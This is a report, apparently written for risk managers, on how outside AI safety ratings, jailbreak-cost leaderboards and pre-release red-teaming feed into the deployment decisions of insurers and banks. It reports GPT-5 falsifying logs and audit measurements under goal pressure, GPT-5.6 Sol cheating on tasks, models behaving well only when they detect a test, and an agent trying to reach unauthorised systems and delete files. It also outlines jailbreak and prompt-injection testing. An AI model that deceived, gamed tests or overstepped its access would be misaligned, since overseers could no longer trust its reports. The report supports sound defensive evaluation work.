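FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak". Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, define this as a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area. The areas are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats. In outline, the formula is:

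estimated cost = price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts spent checking each attack

A further adjustment avoids counting near-identical attacks as separate weaknesses. If each attempt costs 2 cents and an attacker goes through 500 attacks, averaging 20 attempts each, the total cost is $200. If better safeguards make working attacks ten times rarer, the cost rises to $2,000.

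The July results include two versions of the cost:

| Model | Average spend per universal jailbreak found | Simulated attacker's cost, by area |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 in every area |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 in every area |

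The average is FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The simulated attacker needs only one, but pays to confirm that it works reliably. The $14,200 is a statistical minimum, meaning FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least that much. This figure can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better defended.

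A risk manager can compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's budget and what the attacker hopes to gain, which is hard to do with a percentage. Gray Swan reports the chance that a model's chemical-weapons safeguards break within one attempt, which was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would raise the chance of at least one success to about 69% for Gemini and 25% for Astra. A cost estimate already accounts for repeated attempts.

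FAR.AI's figures cover weapons and cyberattacks, so the insurer would have to make its own estimate of what fraud would cost an attacker. Suppose its red team needs two days, at £400 a day, and £50 of model usage to find a reliable way to make the chatbot approve a false claim. Spending £850 wouldn't be worthwhile for someone seeking a single £300 payout, but it would be for a gang expecting £20,000. The insurer could make the attack more expensive with better safeguards, and could reduce the gain by having a person review every claim above £200.

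This reasoning has limits. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker can use it for free. FAR.AI's estimate also assumes the attacker already has its software, and leaves out labour and the risk of getting caught. Skill can make an attack much cheaper. Of 500 attacks an expert put together, 385 worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones.

The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied how the simulated attacker screens attacks, the median cost of breaking Grok 4.5 ranged from about $120 to $925, but it was always the cheapest of the four models.

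FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Its scorer missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had confirmed. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would appear to work about 67% of the time and fall short of the 75% threshold. These misses can't fully explain the result, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. By contrast, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", which doesn't fit the technical report's biology result.

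### From the weakest category to a retest

A red team rarely has time to test everything, and a tracker can help it decide where to start. FAR.AI's results give some support for this. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly did better where low-effort random attacks had already found weaknesses.

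Suppose the insurer has chosen model P from the table above. Its worst score is for jailbreaks, at 60, followed by false answers under pressure, at 50. The red team already tests for jailbreaks every month, so it considers how the second weakness could affect the chatbot. A customer who keeps insisting that a policy covers flood damage might get the chatbot to agree.

The team writes 400 conversations in which a customer pushes for a false answer about cover, and sets aside half of them. In the other 200, the chatbot gives in 36 times (18%). The product team then makes it quote the relevant policy clause before it answers and hand the conversation to a member of staff if the customer still disagrees.

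The chatbot gives in twice (1%) when the red team repeats the first 200 conversations, and eight times (4%) on the 200 that the product team has never seen. The insurer should use the 4% figure, because the product team may have fitted its changes to the examples it had read. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

The team also has to check whether the change has caused new problems. If the chatbot now hands 20% of ordinary questions to a person, up from 5%, the insurer may need more staff or a narrower rule. Once the insurer accepts the change, it adds the new conversations to its monthly tests and records the residual risk. Retesting this way also leaves records an auditor can check, as MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* points out.

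### Setting a trigger for review

A risk manager needs to decide in advance how large a change should start a review. Suppose a tracker tests the insurer's model at the start of each month with 1,000 prompts:

| Month | Unsafe responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 31 | 3.1% |
| February | 28 | 2.8% |
| March | 33 | 3.3% |
| April | 29 | 2.9% |
| May | 29 | 2.9% |
| June | 52 | 5.2% |

On 12 May the developer updated the model without announcing it or changing its name. The rate averaged 3.0% over the first five months, and a single month's result has a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points. If the insurer reviews the model whenever the monthly rate exceeds 4.1%, two standard errors above the average, it has about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Raising the limit to three standard errors (4.6%) reduces that chance to about 2%. June's result exceeds both limits.

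The insurer also needs a fixed maximum, such as 5%. If it recalculated the average every few months, a slow rise could pull the average up too and never set off the first trigger.

The review should first check whether the tracker has changed its scorer or prompts, because either change could produce the same jump. If neither has changed, the insurer repeats its own tests. Suppose the chatbot failed six of 400 in January and now fails 20. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, so a named manager restores the earlier model version, if the developer still offers it, or cuts off the chatbot's access to customer records until the red team has found the cause.

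Many trackers would miss a silent update altogether. FAR.AI adds results when developers release new models, so a developer could weaken an existing model's safeguards without changing the model's leaderboard rank. For example, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards in August. A tracker updated quarterly could take three months to show such a change. For a chatbot with access to customer records, the insurer should run a small set of its own tests every week and use the trackers as a second check.

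### Trends that mislead

An apparent trend can come from a change in the tracker's method rather than in the models. FAR.AI's launch post gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, while the technical report's simulated attacker pays $206. Both figures come from the same July tests, but anyone who read them as successive results would think Grok had become eight times harder to break. When a tracker changes its method, it should publish at least one round of results under both the old and new methods.

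Another weakness of cost estimates is that they can fall even when a model's safeguards stay the same. If a developer halves the price of using its model, an attack costs half as much. A risk manager who tracks costs over time should therefore also track the share of attacks that work.

A rising risk can look flat on a tracker once models have saturated the test it relies on. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AISI had built for testing cyberattack ability. Later models may be even more dangerous, but this test can't show by how much.

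Scores can also improve because developers train towards the test, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. But models can still learn to recognise tests in general, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a score that overstates its safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the international review of that name, lists this problem among its critical findings. To check for it, the insurer can read a sample of real conversations and compare their failure rate with the test results.

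*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index on 1 December designed to stop models from scoring well just by refusing more requests of every kind. The index combines five evaluations and measures both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. A deployer whose tracker measures only refusals should check separately whether a version that looks safer still answers ordinary customers.

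### Which way the risk is moving

Concordia's first report found that the highest risk index any model had reached rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure tracks only the riskiest models to date, so it can never fall and is a poor guide to the typical model. Trends differed between developers. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four domains. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then less risky in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply.

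Growing ability was the clearest cause of the rise in risk. The top score on a test of exploiting software weaknesses rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in one year. Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than others but about equally safe. Safeguards were often poor. On one set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

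AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also points to rising ability, with systems matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. Safeguards have improved too, but unevenly. Timm and colleagues credit the strong results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. The models' immediate predecessors also withstood every attack. The ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four areas and had more universal jailbreaks overall in the random tests.

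Public trackers give conflicting results on open-weight models. Concordia found them roughly as safe as closed models in 2025, except in biology. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst on a new tracker, probably Gray Swan's, of how models behave as autonomous agents. Closed models may have improved more on safety in the past year, or open-weight models may have more trouble with agent tasks than with the questions that many older benchmarks use. A company planning to run an open-weight model as an agent should give more weight to the newer result, because it is closer to the intended use.

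## Frontier developers: outside tests before release

Most public trackers test a model after customers can use it. The leading developers let some government institutes, non-profits and security companies test models before release, while there is still time to fix problems. But the developer decides what the testers see, how long they have and whether their findings affect the release.

### What an outside result can change

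The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two stages of risk assessment. The developer first tests whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds mitigations, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Stage | What outsiders can do | What their result can change |
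|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Repeat the developer's tests, check their design or run different ones | The risk level the developer assigns, and so the safeguards it needs |
| Mitigations | Attack the safeguards, or check the argument that they are good enough | The safeguards themselves, who gets access and when |

The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. For example, a developer's threshold might be 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its own staff might measure 57%. If an outside team repeats the test and gets 63%, the developer may have to treat the model as dangerous and move on to the second stage.

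Outsiders may also supply expertise that the developer lacks. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer has not endorsed its model, so a buyer who sees a list of outside experts should ask what each one did.

The Forum maintains that outside assessments cannot replace internal ones, and its members have an interest in keeping control of release decisions. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do outside assessments and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

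### GPT-5: who tested it and what they found

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In its system card, OpenAI reports that more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on it, an average of roughly 12 hours each. Much of the work focused on gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering.

| Tester | Time or scale | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Ten runs per test | Biology | About as capable as OpenAI's older o3 |
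| Pattern Labs | 36 challenges | Cyberattacks | Solved 25, but none of the four hard ones |
| METR | Three weeks | Risks from autonomous AI | Unlikely to pose the risks tested |
| Apollo Research | Over 4,600 samples | Deception | Deceptive in about 4% of runs, against 8% for o3 |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | Safeguards | Several partial weaknesses |
| Gray Swan | 28,367 attempts | Biology safeguards | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
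| UK AISI | Not published | Capabilities and safeguards | One jailbreak that got past every layer |

CAISI and Microsoft's red team also tested the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks.

Some testers received a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. In the first stage, this helps show what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. The ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tasks, so testing it alone would have revealed almost nothing about what the model could do. The helpful-only version performed about as well as its o3 equivalent.

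The outside results don't seem to have changed the risk levels. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but described the decision as preparation for more capable versions. In cybersecurity, Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and the model also fell below the High threshold in OpenAI's own tests.

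METR's conclusions depended partly on assurances from OpenAI, such as that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also pointed out that it got access too late to guard against some risks. If it had found that the model could sabotage AI research, OpenAI's staff would already have been exposed, because they were using the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testing finished only after broad internal deployment.

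### What OpenAI fixed, and what it left

Outside findings had a clearer effect on the safeguards. Two external teams spent two weeks trying to hijack ChatGPT through its connectors, which link it to outside services and data. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI considered ten of them notable. The company changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release, but left some of the other risks for later. This test is more relevant than the biology results for an insurer that wants to connect a chatbot to email, but OpenAI doesn't list which problems remained.

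OpenAI's biology safeguards had several layers, so a jailbreak that got past the model's training could still be blocked. In one exercise, 19 biologists reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Only three produced information that OpenAI thought practically useful for making a weapon, and its output monitor would have blocked all three.

AISI's jailbreak got past the monitor as well. OpenAI was still patching the vulnerability when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. This judgement about residual risk holds only if OpenAI acts on the warnings before the attacker gets what they need.

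In 80 hours of testing, FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers, but that is a short test. If such a jailbreak took 100 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, an 80-hour test would miss it about 45% of the time.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, recommended the High designation and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI does not say in the card who made the final decision on the release, or whether any outside finding could have stopped it.

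OpenAI also controlled much of what the public learned. Testers worked under confidentiality agreements and needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing, although METR published a full report. OpenAI had the final say over the system card's text. A buyer should therefore look for the tester's own report as well as the developer's summary.

Companies writing instructions for GPT-5 can use a result from Apollo Research, which tested the model under pressure to falsify a log. GPT-5 falsified the log 3.4% of the time when its instructions included an ordinary goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when they called that its only goal and sole measure of success. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also describes the model giving auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations. An insurer, for example, should avoid telling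 a claims assistant that its only goal is to cut costs, and should test how the assistant behaves when targets conflict with accurate records.

### GPT-5.6: findings that changed the safeguards

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026 is an example of outsiders changing a product. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 family, as its *Deployment safety* page shows, but the GPT-5.6 release is better documented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, the most capable of which is Sol. Four private red teams got access on 3 June. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June. OpenAI published the system card for the general release on 9 July.

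Unlike real attackers, the red teams could see how OpenAI's safety monitor reasoned and how its classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards in response to their findings, and reports that it dealt with all of the findings before launch. "Launch" probably means the general release, because the red teams tested for more than a month and so must have continued after the first organisations received the model.

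AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI still released the model, relying on its other safeguards, account bans and continued testing.

OpenAI gives before-and-after figures to show the effect of its fixes on a jailbreak from its internal testing, but not on AISI's jailbreaks. Its best automated jailbreak had a 10% success rate on a set of cyber tasks, which fell to zero after further mitigations. That result applies only to an attack OpenAI's engineers had already seen. On OpenAI's own difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber cases it should have flagged.

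Outsiders also tested what Sol could do. AISI found that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated Sol High for cybersecurity but not Critical, its top level, because the model had not produced a complete working attack on hardened software. METR could not reliably measure how long a software task Sol could complete, because the model cheated unusually often. METR instead used other test results and information from OpenAI to judge that Sol would not fully automate AI research, so the failed measurement did not hold up the release.

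It is less clear why OpenAI began with a limited release. OpenAI continued testing its safeguards during the preview, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the US government had also restricted access to Sol. The documents link the outside findings to changes in the safeguards, but not to the limited release. They also don't name a decision-maker. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and attributes the final approval to "the company's determination".

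A government can overrule a developer's decision to release a model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its June launch. The shutdown was evidently temporary, since Anthropic was adjusting the model's biology safeguards in August. A company that depends on one model needs a fallback, even if outsiders tested the model thoroughly before release.

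Anthropic has also changed its safeguards because of government tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two institutes found blind spots in the company's filters, which Anthropic then improved. One of the institutes' automated systems turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Outside testing carries its own risks because testers often switch safeguards off. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, but Irregular, a security company, had meant to keep its tests isolated. A developer that gives testers a model with fewer safeguards also has to check how they will contain it.

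### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI formally commit to outside testing. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

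Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess such a model, as well as testing it themselves. They must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. The access can include a version with few safeguards and a view of the model's reasoning. Signatories also must not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

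There are two exceptions. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified ones and failed. It can also skip them for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risk it has already found acceptable. To use this second exception, it must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
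- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin.
- It knows of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk.

The comparison has to be made separately for each risk, as GPT-5's test results show. SecureBio found GPT-5 about level with o3 in biology, so OpenAI might have had a case for the exception there if o3 qualified as a reference model. OpenAI's case would have been much weaker in cybersecurity, where Pattern Labs found that GPT-5 had improved on o3.

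The exception saves scarce testers from repeating work on minor updates. But it relies on quick benchmarks, which can miss an ability that appears only when a model has better tools or more time. A buyer can't assume that outsiders tested a model just because its developer signed the Code. The buyer should ask whether the developer used an exception, for which risk and with which reference model.

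The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is no sign so far that it has fined a developer for failing to arrange an outside evaluation.

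American state laws require less testing but more disclosure. When large developers release a new frontier model, laws in California, New York and Illinois require them to report how far outside evaluators were involved, though not all of these laws are in force yet. A developer could meet that duty by reporting that it used none. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly outside audits of whether a developer followed its safety framework and the law's other requirements, but these audits won't rate each model.

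### Grading the developer

Some rating bodies grade companies instead of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the evidence available by 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. The six areas count equally towards the overall score, which runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for current harms |
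|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

"Current harms" is the area closest to how a product behaves, because it includes safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both in this area. The grade also covers privacy and military use, so it is not purely a test of the model. The other areas include whistleblower protection, plans for extreme future risks and public policy.

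Small differences can decide a letter grade. OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report lists its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. xAI's score is 0.05 points short of a D−. If four experts graded each area, one of them could close that gap by raising a single xAI grade from F to D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

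*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated only the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

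These scores measure written commitments rather than how models behave, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present but did not assess their quality.

These findings help explain why it is so hard to predict how a bad outside test will affect a release. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group.

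These two ratings are not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that also supplied indicators and evidence for the framework section of the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would provide.

### What a buyer can infer from a company's grade

Developers object that such grades miss much of their work, a complaint Google DeepMind made to the Guardian in July 2025 about an earlier edition of the Index. The institute partly concedes this, because it relies mainly on public information and can't always tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. It tries to fill the gaps with a survey, but four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer it this time.

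The Frontier Model Forum's point about the lack of common standards also applies here. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but judging by the 54% figure, companies could do much better by adopting practices their competitors already use.

Another objection is that the Index rewards agreement with the institute's politics. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call, organised by the institute itself, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company's position may interest an investor or a regulator, but it is very little help in predicting whether a chatbot will leak an address.

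A company's grade is most useful for judging the supplier. A poor grade for risk assessment may mean that the developer does little outside testing or doesn't disclose it. In either case, the insurer has reason to ask for more evidence. Weak governance may make staff less likely to report a problem, or the company less likely to tell customers about it. These are reasonable concerns in a contract that will last several years.

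The grade does not show which of a developer's models is safest, how often a model fails or whether it suits a particular job. OpenAI's C covers the whole company, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have a type of safeguard that the smaller Luna lacks. Evidence collection for the Index also ended before GPT-5.6 was released. If the insurer were choosing between Sol and Luna, it would have to compare them with its own privacy and hijacking tests.

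## Banks: outside ratings inside model and supplier risk management

Banks were checking models and vetting suppliers long before chatbots were available. If a model that estimates who will repay a loan is wrong, the bank can lose a lot of money and may not find out for years. Supervisors therefore expect banks to control the models they use, and a bank can use a safety rating in those controls without creating a new process.

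### The controls banks already have

For 15 years the main US reference on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the core of the old framework but is less prescriptive, according to *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions.

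SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The controls it describes give a rating several possible places:

| Control | What the bank does | What an outside safety rating can add |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its models, with enough detail to understand the risks of each | An entry giving the rating, model version and test date |
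| Tiers by importance | Ranks models by how much business depends on them and what they are for | Nothing, because this depends on the bank |
| Validation | Has qualified people examine a model's design, data and results, normally before first use | Evidence about the bare model |
| Approval | Decides whether to use the model, and within what limits | A reason to reject a model or ask for more tests |
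| Monitoring | Checks that the model still performs as expected | A warning that a new version behaves differently |

Validation depends on what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. A rating body may well have the expertise and independence, but it has no say in what a bank does with a model. GSA's safety team had a similar problem with Grok, even though it worked inside the agency. A bank therefore needs someone on its own staff with the authority to reject a model that gets a bad rating.

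### Chatbots fall outside the US guidance

A footnote to SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, excludes generative AI (which produces text or images) and AI agents. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Most safety ratings cover these excluded models, and a bank still has to work out suitable controls for them from its own risk management practices. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

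Some of the established methods would be hard to apply to safety ratings. If a credit model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can check the prediction later by counting the defaults. An attack success rate is much harder to check, because the bank doesn't know how many of last year's customers were trying to trick its chatbot. Instead, it has to log incidents and have staff read samples of conversations.

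Stricter rules may not follow quickly. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI.

### When a bank can't inspect the model

The most detailed international guidance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation draft of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out 12 voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. The practices cover generative and agentic AI.

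In Practice 12 of the draft, which covers suppliers, the FSB suggests that institutions use developers' legally required disclosures, the cards that describe a model or system, and certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit. The FSB doesn't name published safety ratings, but it describes a weakness that most of them share. The tools it lists are "generally not tailored to the financial sector", and a card may describe how a developer built a model without explaining how a bank can connect it safely to its own systems. A certificate is even less useful for judging whether a bank can use a model safely, because it covers how the supplier manages AI rather than how often a model fails.

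If a supplier won't provide enough information, the FSB expects the institution to make up for the gap in other ways. The institution can run extra tests before deployment, start with less important and lower-risk uses, supervise the system more closely, or negotiate warranties and indemnities. If none of this brings the risk within its limits, it may decide not to use the model. These options aren't equally good, since an indemnity can repay a bank for a leak of customer data but can't prevent one.

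The Federal Reserve takes a similar position on the conventional models that SR 26-2 covers. Even if a bank never sees a supplier's code or data, it should understand the model's design and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate the product, and monitor the results. A published rating is a weaker check than outside validation because the rating body doesn't know how the bank will use the model.

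The FSB also describes how some large international banks handle AI they buy from suppliers. The banks put it through the same process as models they build themselves, and ask suppliers for standard disclosures in proportion to the risk. When a disclosure is incomplete, they may accept an outside attestation, demand an indemnity or run their own tests. They also read suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that the bank hasn't approved, since a supplier can add a chatbot to software that was approved years ago.

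The FSB tells institutions to build on existing rules about suppliers, including the US regulators' 2023 guidance and the Basel Committee's December 2025 principles on third-party risk. It also cites an April 2026 letter on AI from Australia's banking regulator. In March 2026, a consortium convened by Singapore's central bank produced a toolkit for managing AI risk.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. It still has 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees"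 and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

One case in the final version shows why a bank needs its own tests to find problems that a rating of the model alone could not reveal. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

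### One approval from start to finish

The bank, the supplier and all the figures in this example are invented. The bank wants an assistant for customers who dispute a card payment. Customers will describe the problem and attach receipts. The assistant will look up the payment, explain the customer's rights and pay refunds of up to £200. The bank's database lets it read only the logged-in customer's records, and it may not change an address or move money between accounts.

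The bank expects 20,000 disputes a month and makes the head of card operations responsible for the assistant. Disputes aren't critical to the bank's survival, so it rates their importance as moderate. It rates the risk as high because the assistant handles personal data and pays out money. The FSB also distinguishes importance from risk, though it accepts that an institution may assess both in a single process. Its example is an agent with a minor job that could still do serious harm because it has access to computer systems or sensitive data.

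The risk team picks three hazards: revealing another customer's data, obeying instructions hidden in a receipt, and giving wrong information about a customer's rights. It sets a limit for each before anyone runs a test, which the FSB advises doing where possible. The limit for wrong information is 2%, because the bank's call-centre staff get about 2% of these questions wrong. Each limit applies to the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level, so a lucky result on a small test isn't enough to pass.

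A bank is choosing among five models. Its rule is to drop any model that fails more than 5% of the privacy prompts in an outside benchmark, which rules out two. It prefers the cheapest of the other three, which fails 3%. The testers gave typed English prompts to the model on its own, without tools, so the rating is no evidence of how it handles hidden instructions or card disputes. They ran the test four months ago, and the rating may not apply to the new version the supplier has released since. The supplier agrees to keep the rated version available for a year.

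**The bank's own tests.** Staff who didn't build the assistant test the complete system:

| Hazard | Limit | Failures in first test | Highest plausible rate | Failures after changes | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing another customer's data | 0.5% | 0 of 600 | 0.5% | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a receipt | 1% | 12 of 400 | 4.8% | 0 of 400 | 0.7% |
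| Wrong information about rights | 2% | 4 of 500 | 1.8% | 3 of 500 | 1.5% |

The assistant fails on hidden instructions, a hazard that the rating didn't cover.

The bank adds a program that extracts only the date, amount and shop's name from each receipt and rejects anything in an unexpected format, so the model no longer sees the rest of the document. Staff approve every refund over £50, and the bank caps automatic refunds at a total of £2,000 a day. The testers then repeat all three tests with new cases. This time the assistant passes, though one successful attack in the 400 receipts would have made it fail.

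Some risk of theft and data leaks remains. An attacker who finds a receipt that still works can take at most £6,000 over an unwatched three-day weekend. The data test found no leaks, but if 200 people a month tried to get somebody else's records, that result alone couldn't rule out one leak a month. The database controls give the bank a separate reason to expect fewer.

Wrong information is likely to affect far more customers. At 3 errors in 500, the assistant would mislead about 120 customers a month, though it could plausibly be about 300. The bank decides to send every customer a standard statement of their rights and to have staff check every refused claim. The head of card operations signs a record of these figures, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and the bank adds the record to the inventory.

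**Retesting and withdrawal.** The approval lasts a year and initially covers 5% of customers. The bank will retest the assistant if the supplier changes the model, if the bank adds a tool or a new kind of document, or if the model's outside privacy result rises above 5%. The bank will switch the assistant off after one confirmed leak of another customer's data, or if refunds hit the cap on two days in a week. Staff would then handle disputes by hand, so the bank has to keep enough people who know how.

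The rating's only direct effect in this example was to remove two of the five models. If a full set of tests costs £40,000 per model and the bank would otherwise have tested all five, removing them saved it £80,000.

### Delay and duplicated work

If a bank takes ten weeks to test a model and the supplier releases a new one every eight, the bank will always approve a version that the supplier has already replaced. A contract that keeps the old version available helps for a while, but the bank may then miss security improvements in the new one. The bank could instead run a short set of tests on each update and repeat the full set only if the results change.

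Delaying deployment can also be unsafe. The FSB notes that a bank that doesn't adopt AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud. If a new system would prevent £30,000 of fraud a week, a ten-week approval would lead to £300,000 in avoidable losses. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need may justify using a conventional model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank could reasonably do the same with a fraud tool built on a language model, as long as the tool could only flag payments, not block them.

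Tests sometimes lead a bank to hold back a poor system. The FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing one. The new model didn't consistently perform better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. This was an internal performance test, not an outside safety rating, but it shows a bank accepting a result that went against its plans.

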